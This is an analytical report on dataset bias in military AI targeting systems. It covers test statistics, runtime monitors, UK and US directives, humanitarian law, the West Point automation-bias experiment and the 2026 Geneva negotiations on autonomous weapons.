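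The paper illustrates this need with a test that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, reported in 2020. Google's image-labelling service called a handheld thermometer a "gun" when the hand holding it was dark-skinned and an "electronic device" when the hand was light-skinned. An army that built a threat detector on civilian data with such a bias might never discover the bias unless it could trace where the pictures came from.

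Most of the twelve questions concern origin and handling. To judge whether data fit a particular mission, a user also needs to know what is in them. The failures described so far suggest these entries:

| Entry in the record | What the user can check |
| --- | --- |
| Number of flights and of different vehicles for each season, terrain, height and sensor | Whether the mission falls in a gap |
| What the labeller knew besides the image | Whether "tank" or "combatant" was an assumption |
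| How often a second labeller disagreed | How far to trust the labels and the test scores |
| Which categories contain synthetic images | Whether rendering could act as a shortcut |
| How developers divided the data for testing | Whether near-identical frames appear in both sets |
| Date of the newest images | Whether uniforms, vehicles or buildings have changed since |
| Models trained on the data | Whom to warn when somebody finds an error |

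JSP 936 requires the ministry's teams to document the source of all data used for training and testing, including data from third parties. British companies that use Ukraine's platform could find this difficult, because they cannot download the videos and would need the Ukrainian ministry to supply the record. Enabled Intelligence, which has not said publicly where its half-million hours of footage came from, would presumably have to tell a British buyer.

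A record's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. If soldiers list every dead man of fighting age as an enemy, readers of the sheet won't see the problem unless somebody has written that rule down.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

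(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent after about 2,995 trials. A run of 3,000 trials without failure therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. If one failure occurs, reaching the same conclusion takes about 4,750 trials.

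The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Four kinds of weather, three camera angles, two sensors and five terrains make 120 combinations, so showing the claim separately for each takes 360,000 trials. A developer who accepts weaker evidence about each combination needs far fewer, as long as the trials are spread evenly:

| Claim shown separately for | Trials in total | Trials per combination | Failure rate that a single combination could still have |
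| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole mix | 3,000 | 25 | 11% |
| Each weather, angle, sensor and terrain | 15,000 | 125 | 2.4% |
| Each pair, such as snow in a city | 60,000 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Each full combination | 360,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The last column gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, when a combination's trials produce no failures. With 3,000 trials in total, the detector could fail one time in nine when an infrared camera looks straight down on a snowy city and still meet the claim across the whole mix. The third row is probably a reasonable compromise if failures come mostly from one or two conditions at a time.

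Even an excellent detector would struggle to meet the full requirement. One that fails once in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Across 120 combinations it would fail about 36 times, and about 31 combinations would miss the zero-failure standard. A sensible test plan therefore allows a few failures and adds trials to compensate.

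The trials must also be independent. A drone camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same tractor, they count as little more than one trial. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames per flight and r, from 0 to 1, measures how alike their results are. With 100 frames per flight and an r of 0.5, it takes about 1,500 flights to match 3,000 independent trials.

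Wrong labels are another limitation. Corso and colleagues cite label error rates of 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 6 per cent for ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Both exceed the 0.1 per cent that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate. When the detector's output differs from the label, somebody has to find out which is wrong.

A manufacturer can also pass by repeating the test until its system succeeds. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test of 3,000 trials. If the manufacturer makes trivial changes between attempts and tries 14 times, it has a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once. Buyers should ask for the results of every attempt, and ideally run the final test themselves on data the manufacturer has never seen.

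### What simulation and pooling can save

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, acknowledges that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. It calls for simulation to extend live tests, provided that testers continually compare the simulation's predictions with physical results.

Simulation can replace most of the 360,000 live trials if it ranks the combinations correctly. Testers could run all 120 in a simulator, then field-test the ten worst with 3,000 trials each, for a total of 30,000. They would also need to field-test a random sample of the other combinations to check the ranking. This approach doesn't work if the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure. For example, simulated voyages without sea spray would not have revealed the drone boats' trouble with a wet lens, however many were run.

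DOT&E also wants to combine data from contractors' tests, government tests and early use by troops. This can avoid much repeated testing, but the trials should use the same version of the software and the same definition of failure. Contractors have a reason to choose easy conditions, so 2,000 of their trials on clear days should not make up for a shortage of trials in fog. Developers cannot simply carry over old results after retraining, because the new version may have lost abilities the old one had.

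### Detecting unfamiliar input

A network's confidence score can stay high on an image unlike the training data, so some designs add a separate monitor that checks for a resemblance. One common method measures how far the values computed in the network's last layers are from those for the training images, and flags the image if the distance is too great. This helps with new weather, places and sensors, but not when familiar objects become rarer or the training labels were wrong, because the images still resemble the training data.

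Suppose a monitor flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar frames and 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, it flags 80 of those and 495 familiar frames, so 86 per cent of its flags are false and an operator will soon ignore them. If the unit then moves to a region where half the frames are unfamiliar, the share of frames flagged jumps from about 6 to 42 per cent. That rise can give a clear warning that the system has left the conditions it was trained for, even if the operator ignores individual flags.

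An accurate model is not necessarily good at flagging unfamiliar input, so a buyer has to test that ability separately. Corso and colleagues' overall reliability score averages the five properties they measured, which can hide a weakness in any one of them. A model that scores 0.95 on each of the other four and 0.2 on flagging unfamiliar input still averages 0.8. The 2023 study supports testing the monitor, but its models were not fielded weapons, so it does not show how well a monitor would work over a battlefield.

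JSP 936 requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour on input from outside the approved domain, but they can do so only for the examples they test. A monitor that passes tests with snow, jungle and a cracked lens may still fail to detect smoke.

### Refusing to act at low confidence

A system can also abstain, or decline to act, when its confidence is too low. In an invented example, a detector raises 1,000 alerts. It gives 600 of them a confidence score above 0.9, and 5 per cent of these are wrong. Of the 400 with lower scores, 30 per cent are wrong. The system makes 150 errors if it acts on every alert. Abstaining below 0.9 reduces the errors to 30, but the system then also fails to act on 280 correct alerts.

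This rule works only if wrong alerts tend to have low scores. In snow, the same detector might score 900 of 1,000 alerts above 0.9 and be wrong about 540 of them. The rule would then block the other 100 alerts and let the 540 errors through. It would probably also have let through most of the errors made by the overconfident Air Force program.

Developers can also run several models and have the system abstain when they disagree. Research cited by Corso and colleagues found that combinations work best when the models are accurate and make different errors. Combining two models with accuracies of 76.5 and 75.5 per cent raised accuracy by about 7 per cent. Models trained on the same dataset are likely to share its gaps, so five detectors trained on Ukrainian footage may all make the same mistake about a vehicle in Taiwan.

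The best recent measurement comes from the off-road trial by Triest and colleagues. The evidence that their more cautious planner is safer is based on very few collisions, but the planner drove only about 6 per cent more slowly than the ordinary learned version.

The right response to abstention depends on the system. A weapon that abstains can hold fire, but a supply vehicle that stops whenever its software is uncertain may leave its crew under shelling. JSP 936 therefore asks designers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" (stop safely) or "fail operational" (keep working). Software that counts civilians must never record an unknown count as zero. If it has no view inside a building, it should report the count as missing.

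### Limits on area, time and target type

Designers can reduce the number of errors without improving the detector at all, by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search. The expected number of false matches is

civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × false-positive rate

If a system encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, it will encounter 200 while searching 50 square kilometres for two hours. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, two of them will match the target profile. Cutting the search to 5 square kilometres and half an hour reduces the encounters to five and the expected false matches to 0.05. Restricting the profile to tanks, which fewer civilian vehicles resemble, should also lower the false-positive rate.

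The limits depend on other information being right. A drone that has drifted 400 metres without satellite navigation may be outside its permitted area while its computer places it inside, so the boundary needs a margin at least as large as the likely drift. In Minab, a tighter boundary around the listed site would still have contained the school. The calculation is also based on ordinary traffic, but a column of refugees could bring hundreds of vehicles into a small area within minutes.

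### Monitoring after fielding

JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor both the operating environment and the system's performance. Monitoring the environment is easier, because software can track the share of unfamiliar frames or the number of alerts per hour without anyone knowing whether the system was right. Measuring performance requires someone to find out what was really there.

A small random sample of alerts can reveal a large drop in accuracy. If 90 per cent of alerts are normally correct, a unit could check 30 a week and investigate whenever seven or more are wrong. While accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, it would investigate needlessly in about 3 per cent of weeks. If accuracy fell to 70 per cent, it would have an 84 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. The sample has to be random because soldiers are more likely to check the alerts they already doubt.

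Checking alerts doesn't reveal the objects the software missed, so the unit also has to search some footage that produced no alerts. Monitoring is hardest for drones that explode on impact, especially those without a radio link, because the explosion usually destroys the evidence of what the software detected.

### British and American requirements

Many of these safeguards are already compulsory in Britain, at least on paper. The directive distinguishes what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. They must keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by another team. After an update, they must test the system's old abilities as well as its new ones. They must not adopt AI for a purpose if uncertainty about how the system will behave presents too much risk.

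The directive's most useful protection against shortcuts is collecting the verification data separately, but it calls for this only where possible. Teams that divide a single dataset instead should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. If all the tanks in the dataset stand on gravel, they will also stand on gravel in the verification data, so testing won't reveal whether the software relies on the gravel to identify them.

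The UK Ministry of Defence also sets no pass marks, because it considers AI systems too varied for fixed rules. Two projects could comply after very different amounts of testing. Where AI replaces human judgement, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one, but this requires measuring how often people make mistakes, and the Maven team had no such measurement. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point", since many of the tools needed to apply it were still in development.

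In a corporate report that followed the 2025 defence review, the UK Ministry of Defence still called the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook from the ministry's AI centre that indicates what evidence suppliers will have to provide. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool created with the ministry's research laboratory. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the ministry applies its rules.

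*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, proposes that developers state each claim about a system explicitly, attach the evidence for it and plan how to keep it true after fielding. Kapusta and colleagues want a common method because specialists now tend to work separately, so a safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a manipulated image could make it swerve. They admit that testers often need more data than anyone can feasibly collect, and their proposal does not bind any programme.

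DOT&E, the office that would check such claims independently, has shrunk. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5. DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

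The number of programmes fell less sharply than the number of staff, so the load rose from about 3.0 programmes per post to 3.8. The comparison is rough because the dates differ slightly and contractors do some of the work. But GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

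Weapons that the Pentagon buys through its fast track get even less scrutiny. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. The figures cover weapons of every kind, but the lack of scrutiny is likely to affect AI systems more than most, because each retraining creates a new version to test.

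Congress can still demand some openness. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the law requires DOT&E to submit an unclassified version of any classified report at the same time. The public could learn from these versions how accurate a system like Maven is now, if DOT&E has the staff to test it and includes the figures.

### Controls on sharing battlefield data

When Ukraine lets a foreign company train on its footage, any error in the labels can end up in another army's weapons. States could treat such data like arms, whose exporters commonly need a licence that names the user and restricts resale. These limits would be harder to enforce on data, because a file can be copied without removing the original, and a trained model can provide much of the footage's value without containing any frames.

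Ukraine's sandbox deals with the first problem by keeping the videos in one place. It does less about the second, because the finished models leave the sandbox.

Britain's rules are stricter for using foreign AI and data than for sharing its own. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, a senior official must be satisfied that they meet British policy. Before Britain shares its own, the official should be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner will use them in line with that policy. Under the directive, teams are also to check whether foreign export controls on data would stop them from maintaining or changing a system later.

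CIGI proposes formal data-exchange agreements between all the parties involved, modelled on disarmament treaties in which a global framework leaves room for regional rules. Privacy International wants a binding international instrument on autonomous weapons that covers their development, export and use. Both proposals aim mainly at lawful and responsible use, so neither would by itself ensure accurate data.

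A licence could do more for accuracy if it provided for recalls, as with faulty products. If the Ukrainian ministry discovered that 2,000 frames labelled "tank" show inflatable decoys, it could use a register of every model trained on those frames to warn each user and require retraining. The register would need the name and version of each model but none of the footage, so secrecy is a weak reason for not keeping one.

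## Human control and legal limits on lethal use

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, regulates attacks and the conduct of the people who plan and order them. It has no rule about training data, but dataset bias becomes a legal matter when it leads someone to attack the wrong person, undercount the civilians nearby or skip a check they could have made.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

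Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Most states have ratified the protocol, but the United States and Turkey have not. The hypothetical target profile described earlier flagged 219 people, of whom 48 were fighters. An army that attacked everyone on that list without further checks could not credibly claim to be sure of their status.

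Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. If software counts 13 people in a building with 30 people inside, and the commander has no reason to doubt the count, the strike may be lawful even though it kills more than twice as many people as expected.

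The duty to take precautions partly closes that gap. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. A commander who knows that the software counts phones, in a district where few people own one, does have a reason to distrust the number. This is probably why Bruun and Bo think bias threatens compliance with precautions more than with the other two principles.

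They also argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty rather than just good practice. The duty of constant care covers the whole civilian population, including children, old people and people with disabilities. If an army knows that its software tends to miss some of them and could feasibly correct this, it is hard to argue that leaving the fault in place meets that duty. The argument seems sound, but "feasible" is open to wide interpretation, and Bruun and Bo accept that states and experts have yet to work out what the duty would require in practice. Their own suggestions are more representative data and more human control. For an autonomous weapon, most of that control has to come before launch, by using the weapon only where identifying its target does not depend on judging what people are doing. Their example is a clearly identifiable military object in an area without civilians.

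IHL also prohibits adverse distinction, meaning discrimination based on race, religion, sex and similar grounds. The rule clearly covers how a party treats people in its power, such as prisoners, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers targeting. Suppose one detector misses 10 per cent of all civilians, while another misses 5 per cent of one ethnic group and 15 per cent of another group of the same size. Both miss the same number of people, so a proportionality assessment might treat them alike. If the ban on adverse distinction covers targeting, an army that knowingly chose the second detector could be breaking the law even if each of its strikes was proportionate.

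### The argument for a ban

Some states and campaigners want to go beyond these duties and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The part of their case that concerns training data can be set out like this:

1. Learned systems fail systematically on what their training data lack.
2. Nobody can represent combat fully in advance.
3. Tests cannot find all the resulting failures.
4. Nobody can correct an autonomous weapon after launch.
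5. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people.

There is good evidence that a learned system will fail on some unfamiliar things and that nobody can reliably say which. Such systems often cope with things missing from their training data. The simulated drone detectors that had seen very little bad weather still did fairly well in one mixed set, and Maven's scores in Ukraine began to recover after retraining. But Maven was retrained only after it had failed on tanks in snow, and by then an autonomous weapon with the same fault would already have been attacking. Even models trained on data from across the internet lose accuracy when the camera points straight down.

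Training data do not need to cover every war when the target is an object that looks military. To send a missile against a warship, an army needs pictures of warships at sea, and it can restrict the weapon to a stretch of water. This approach works much less well for people. A person may be a lawful target because he belongs to an armed group, which a camera cannot record, and he stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The enemy also has every reason to behave in ways that the data do not contain.

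A weapon's measured error rate holds only for the conditions in the test, which weakens the objection that a low, known rate ought to be enough because no army tests a recruit in every situation either. Systematic errors also fall on particular people. Suppose a soldier and a weapon each wrongly attack one civilian in 1,000. The soldier's mistakes may be scattered, but the weapon's may all involve farmers carrying irrigation pipes, who make up one civilian in 1,000. The weapon would then attack every such farmer it meets, despite having the same error rate as the soldier. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to diplomats in Geneva by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, adds that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave.

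Designers can include a command that calls off an autonomous weapon after launch, but it works only if the radio link holds and someone notices the mistake in time. Armies have lawfully fired artillery shells for centuries, even though nobody can recall them. However, a shell lands roughly where a person aimed it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision. Short flights over small areas reduce this difference but do not eliminate it.

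Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion on their own, because they also apply to weapons that attack tanks. The conclusion follows only if sensors also reveal much less about a person's legal status than about a tank's. That is plainly true of fighters without uniforms in a town, but less obvious for uniformed soldiers crossing a minefield in an area that civilians left two years ago. In the second case, the main reasons for a ban are that surrender and wounds are hard to recognise and that an army may later use the same weapon where there are civilians. Stop Killer Robots also argues that steps to reduce bias cannot eliminate it, while a ban on weapons that target people would rule out biased automated killing altogether.

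### The argument against new restrictions

Opponents of a ban first point out that the soldiers these weapons would replace get tired, frightened and angry, and have killed many civilians because of assumptions about how an enemy looks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

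Acheson (2025) responded to this kind of argument in a talk, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, by saying that AI amplifies human bias as well as reproducing it. A fault in software affects every unit that uses it, while one officer's prejudice affects the cases he handles. But using the same software across units also supports the opposing argument, because engineers can test it on 10,000 images and send one correction to every unit, and nobody can do either with officers.

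More precise guidance could also spare civilians. A drone that loses its radio link 200 metres from a truck may come down on a house, whereas one that steers itself for the last 200 metres will probably hit the truck. But this only reduces the harm from missing the chosen target. In Minab, the missile struck the building listed in the database, so greater precision would not have saved the school.

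Others hold that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate took this position in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, according to an automatic transcript. He said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. He also said that such weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, but offered no figures. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is already unlawful to use among civilians, but existing law does not specify how much testing is needed to show that a weapon can tell them apart, so each state decides for itself. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A treaty would help with this only if the states that build the weapons joined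 it.

### A comparison that could settle part of the dispute

Both sides make claims about error rates that a fair comparison should be able to test. Soldiers alone, soldiers with decision-support software and an autonomous weapon would each carry out the same missions, with the same information and rules, on a range with actors or dummies as civilians. Observers would record how many civilians each wrongly attacked or failed to notice for every real target hit, separately for each kind of terrain and group of people. If soldiers wrongly attacked a civilian in 2 per cent of trials and the weapon in 1 per cent, it would take about 2,300 trials of each to show the difference reliably.

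A range test would probably overstate how well soldiers perform, because they would know that nobody was shooting at them. It would also overstate the weapon's performance, because the organisers can stage only the surprises they think of. Records from real wars would be more realistic, but armies rarely release them.

The error rate per attack is also not enough to compare automated with human targeting. If automation halves the share of attacks that kill civilians but lets an army carry out three times as many attacks, the number that kill civilians rises by half. The comparison has to cover whole campaigns, including strikes the army would not have made without automation. Even then, it would not persuade someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to select a person to kill, however accurate the machine is.

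### What the West Point experiment measured

Human approval, which many governments offer as the answer to dataset bias, works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias makes that less likely.

Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a little extra credit for taking part. For comparison, they used a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

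All participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten identifications, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether it was right.

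The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves, and only the advice from an AI.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI recommendation | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow a correct AI recommendation | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

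The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the two surveys took place three years apart, one before and one after the release of ChatGPT.

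The figures for people who did not follow correct advice look unreliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five rounds each and an AI in four of the nine equally likely conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in only about 262 of them, yet the reported total is 516. The table therefore seems to include advice that agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the answer would count as distrusting the algorithm. This problem should not affect the automation-bias counts, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

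Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, human approval would stop roughly 70 of every 100 wrong recommendations. About 23 would match the cadet's own mistake, and about 8 more would lead a cadet to abandon a correct answer. Approval could stop a larger share in real targeting, because people and software often make the same mistake by chance when there are only two possible answers.

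There are stronger reasons to think it would be lower. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while an officer who receives an alert usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment's advice was wrong half the time, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate. The study did not measure failures to act when the software gives no alert, which is how an officer would overlook civilians a detector had missed.

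Cadets also changed their answer more often when the source had supposedly been thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests covered the conditions of use. But officers would also trust a system more in the jungle because it had done well in the desert, and those with good training might be the most inclined to do so.

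### Speed and jamming

Approval also takes time, and armies buy this software to save time. Kahn and colleagues report that a US corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If 20 people had each worked 12 hours to process them, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time, though the real staffing is not public and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare an address with a recent satellite picture, but the 20 seconds per target that Israeli officers described for Lavender would not be. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think those accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the Israeli army's rules about acceptable confidence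 mattered more.

More time to review a target helps only if the reviewer has information that the software did not use. The most valuable checks are therefore a fresh image, a report from the ground or a call to someone who knows the district.

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, removing human control altogether. The drone can then break off, continue towards a target that the pilot has already confirmed, or search for a new one. Breaking off is the safest option for civilians, but jamming is a major reason why most Ukrainian strikes with exploding drones fail, so an army that always required drones to break off would lose much of their value. If the drone continues towards a confirmed target, such as a truck, a person has still chosen the target, and dataset bias can do harm mainly by making the software lose the truck or confuse it with another vehicle. If the drone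 searches for a new target, the choice of target depends entirely on the training data and on the limits that people set before launch.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

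The directive's only sentence on bias is the department's promise to minimise unintended bias. It does not explain how to measure bias, for which groups, or how much is too much. Other clauses are more useful against dataset bias, though they do not mention it. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment differ substantially from those already approved. This should cover a weapon that the army adapts from desert to jungle, but it may not cover one that the army moves there unchanged, because the clause refers to modified versions.

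Decision-support software gets less attention because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive probably doesn't cover Maven, although Maven's errors can also kill people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requiring it to review the text every year. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it by the end of the year.

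Congress may put some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. It would write the existing review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central register of failures and near misses. Investigators lacked such records in most of the cases described earlier. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang considers the Senate text's chances uncertain. The Senate bill would rely on the testing office, DOT&E, to check that the weapons work, but that office has already lost much of its staff, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut its budget by two thirds.

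### The Geneva text on bias

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements for a possible agreement. Its draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 included a clause under which states should "prevent and mitigate" unintended bias as far as they can. The clause named only data sets as a source of bias. A separate clause used similar words for automation bias.

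*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that an earlier version asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. The chair's team also removed a mention of AI models so that the clause would cover other software. Dropping "detect" seems a loss, even though "prevent" sounds stronger, because most dataset bias is found only when someone looks for it.

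The introduction to these clauses lists them as measures states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". That wording is hard to reconcile with the argument that IHL already requires states to reduce bias. Stop Killer Robots asked for the phrase to be deleted so that the measures could become legal rules, and preferred the term "algorithmic bias". Some observers wanted the text to connect bias with the principle of distinction. This link would probably have been more useful than changing the term, because it would have made clear that a biased target profile can lead to an unlawful attack.

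Other parts of the draft would limit the damage bias can do. One would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Others recommend defining a perimeter, providing a way to deactivate the weapon, and using it only against military objects. Restricting use to military objects comes close to a ban on targeting people, but the draft only recommends it.

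The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the text was not yet public. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that it included a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and a broad range of measures to reduce risk. He did not mention whether the text kept the clause on data sets.

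Austria complained that a few delegations had secured the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. France listed subjects missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. All three matter for dataset bias, since every retraining modifies the system. However, a Turkish statement made hours before the adoption implies that legal reviews of weapons had moved from "should" to "must", at least for states that already had such a duty. Turkey also recorded its view that nothing in the report requires states to share training data.

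The group also agreed on a description of the weapons under discussion. The chair explained in another United Nations transcript that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. It covers a weapon that chooses for itself among a class of targets, such as tanks, but not one directed at a particular formation that soldiers have identified. The drone in Zaporizhzhia shows that this distinction may be hard to make, because operators reportedly chose the petrol station and left the choice of tank to the software.

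### The November 2026 conference

The convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November was to make the next decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal talks on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict the weapons. Khaama Press, citing a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed.

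The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, so the goal is a text by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, said it regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Stop Killer Robots, which also wants a ban on weapons that target people, called the result weakened.

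Russia had said in September that it would support more discussion in Geneva, but that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The United States had asked for a mandate of several years to work out in more detail how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. The US position leaves room for agreement on better testing and on reviews after retraining, which the American delegate said was unfinished work. It leaves much less room for a ban, which a single objection can block under the consensus rule.
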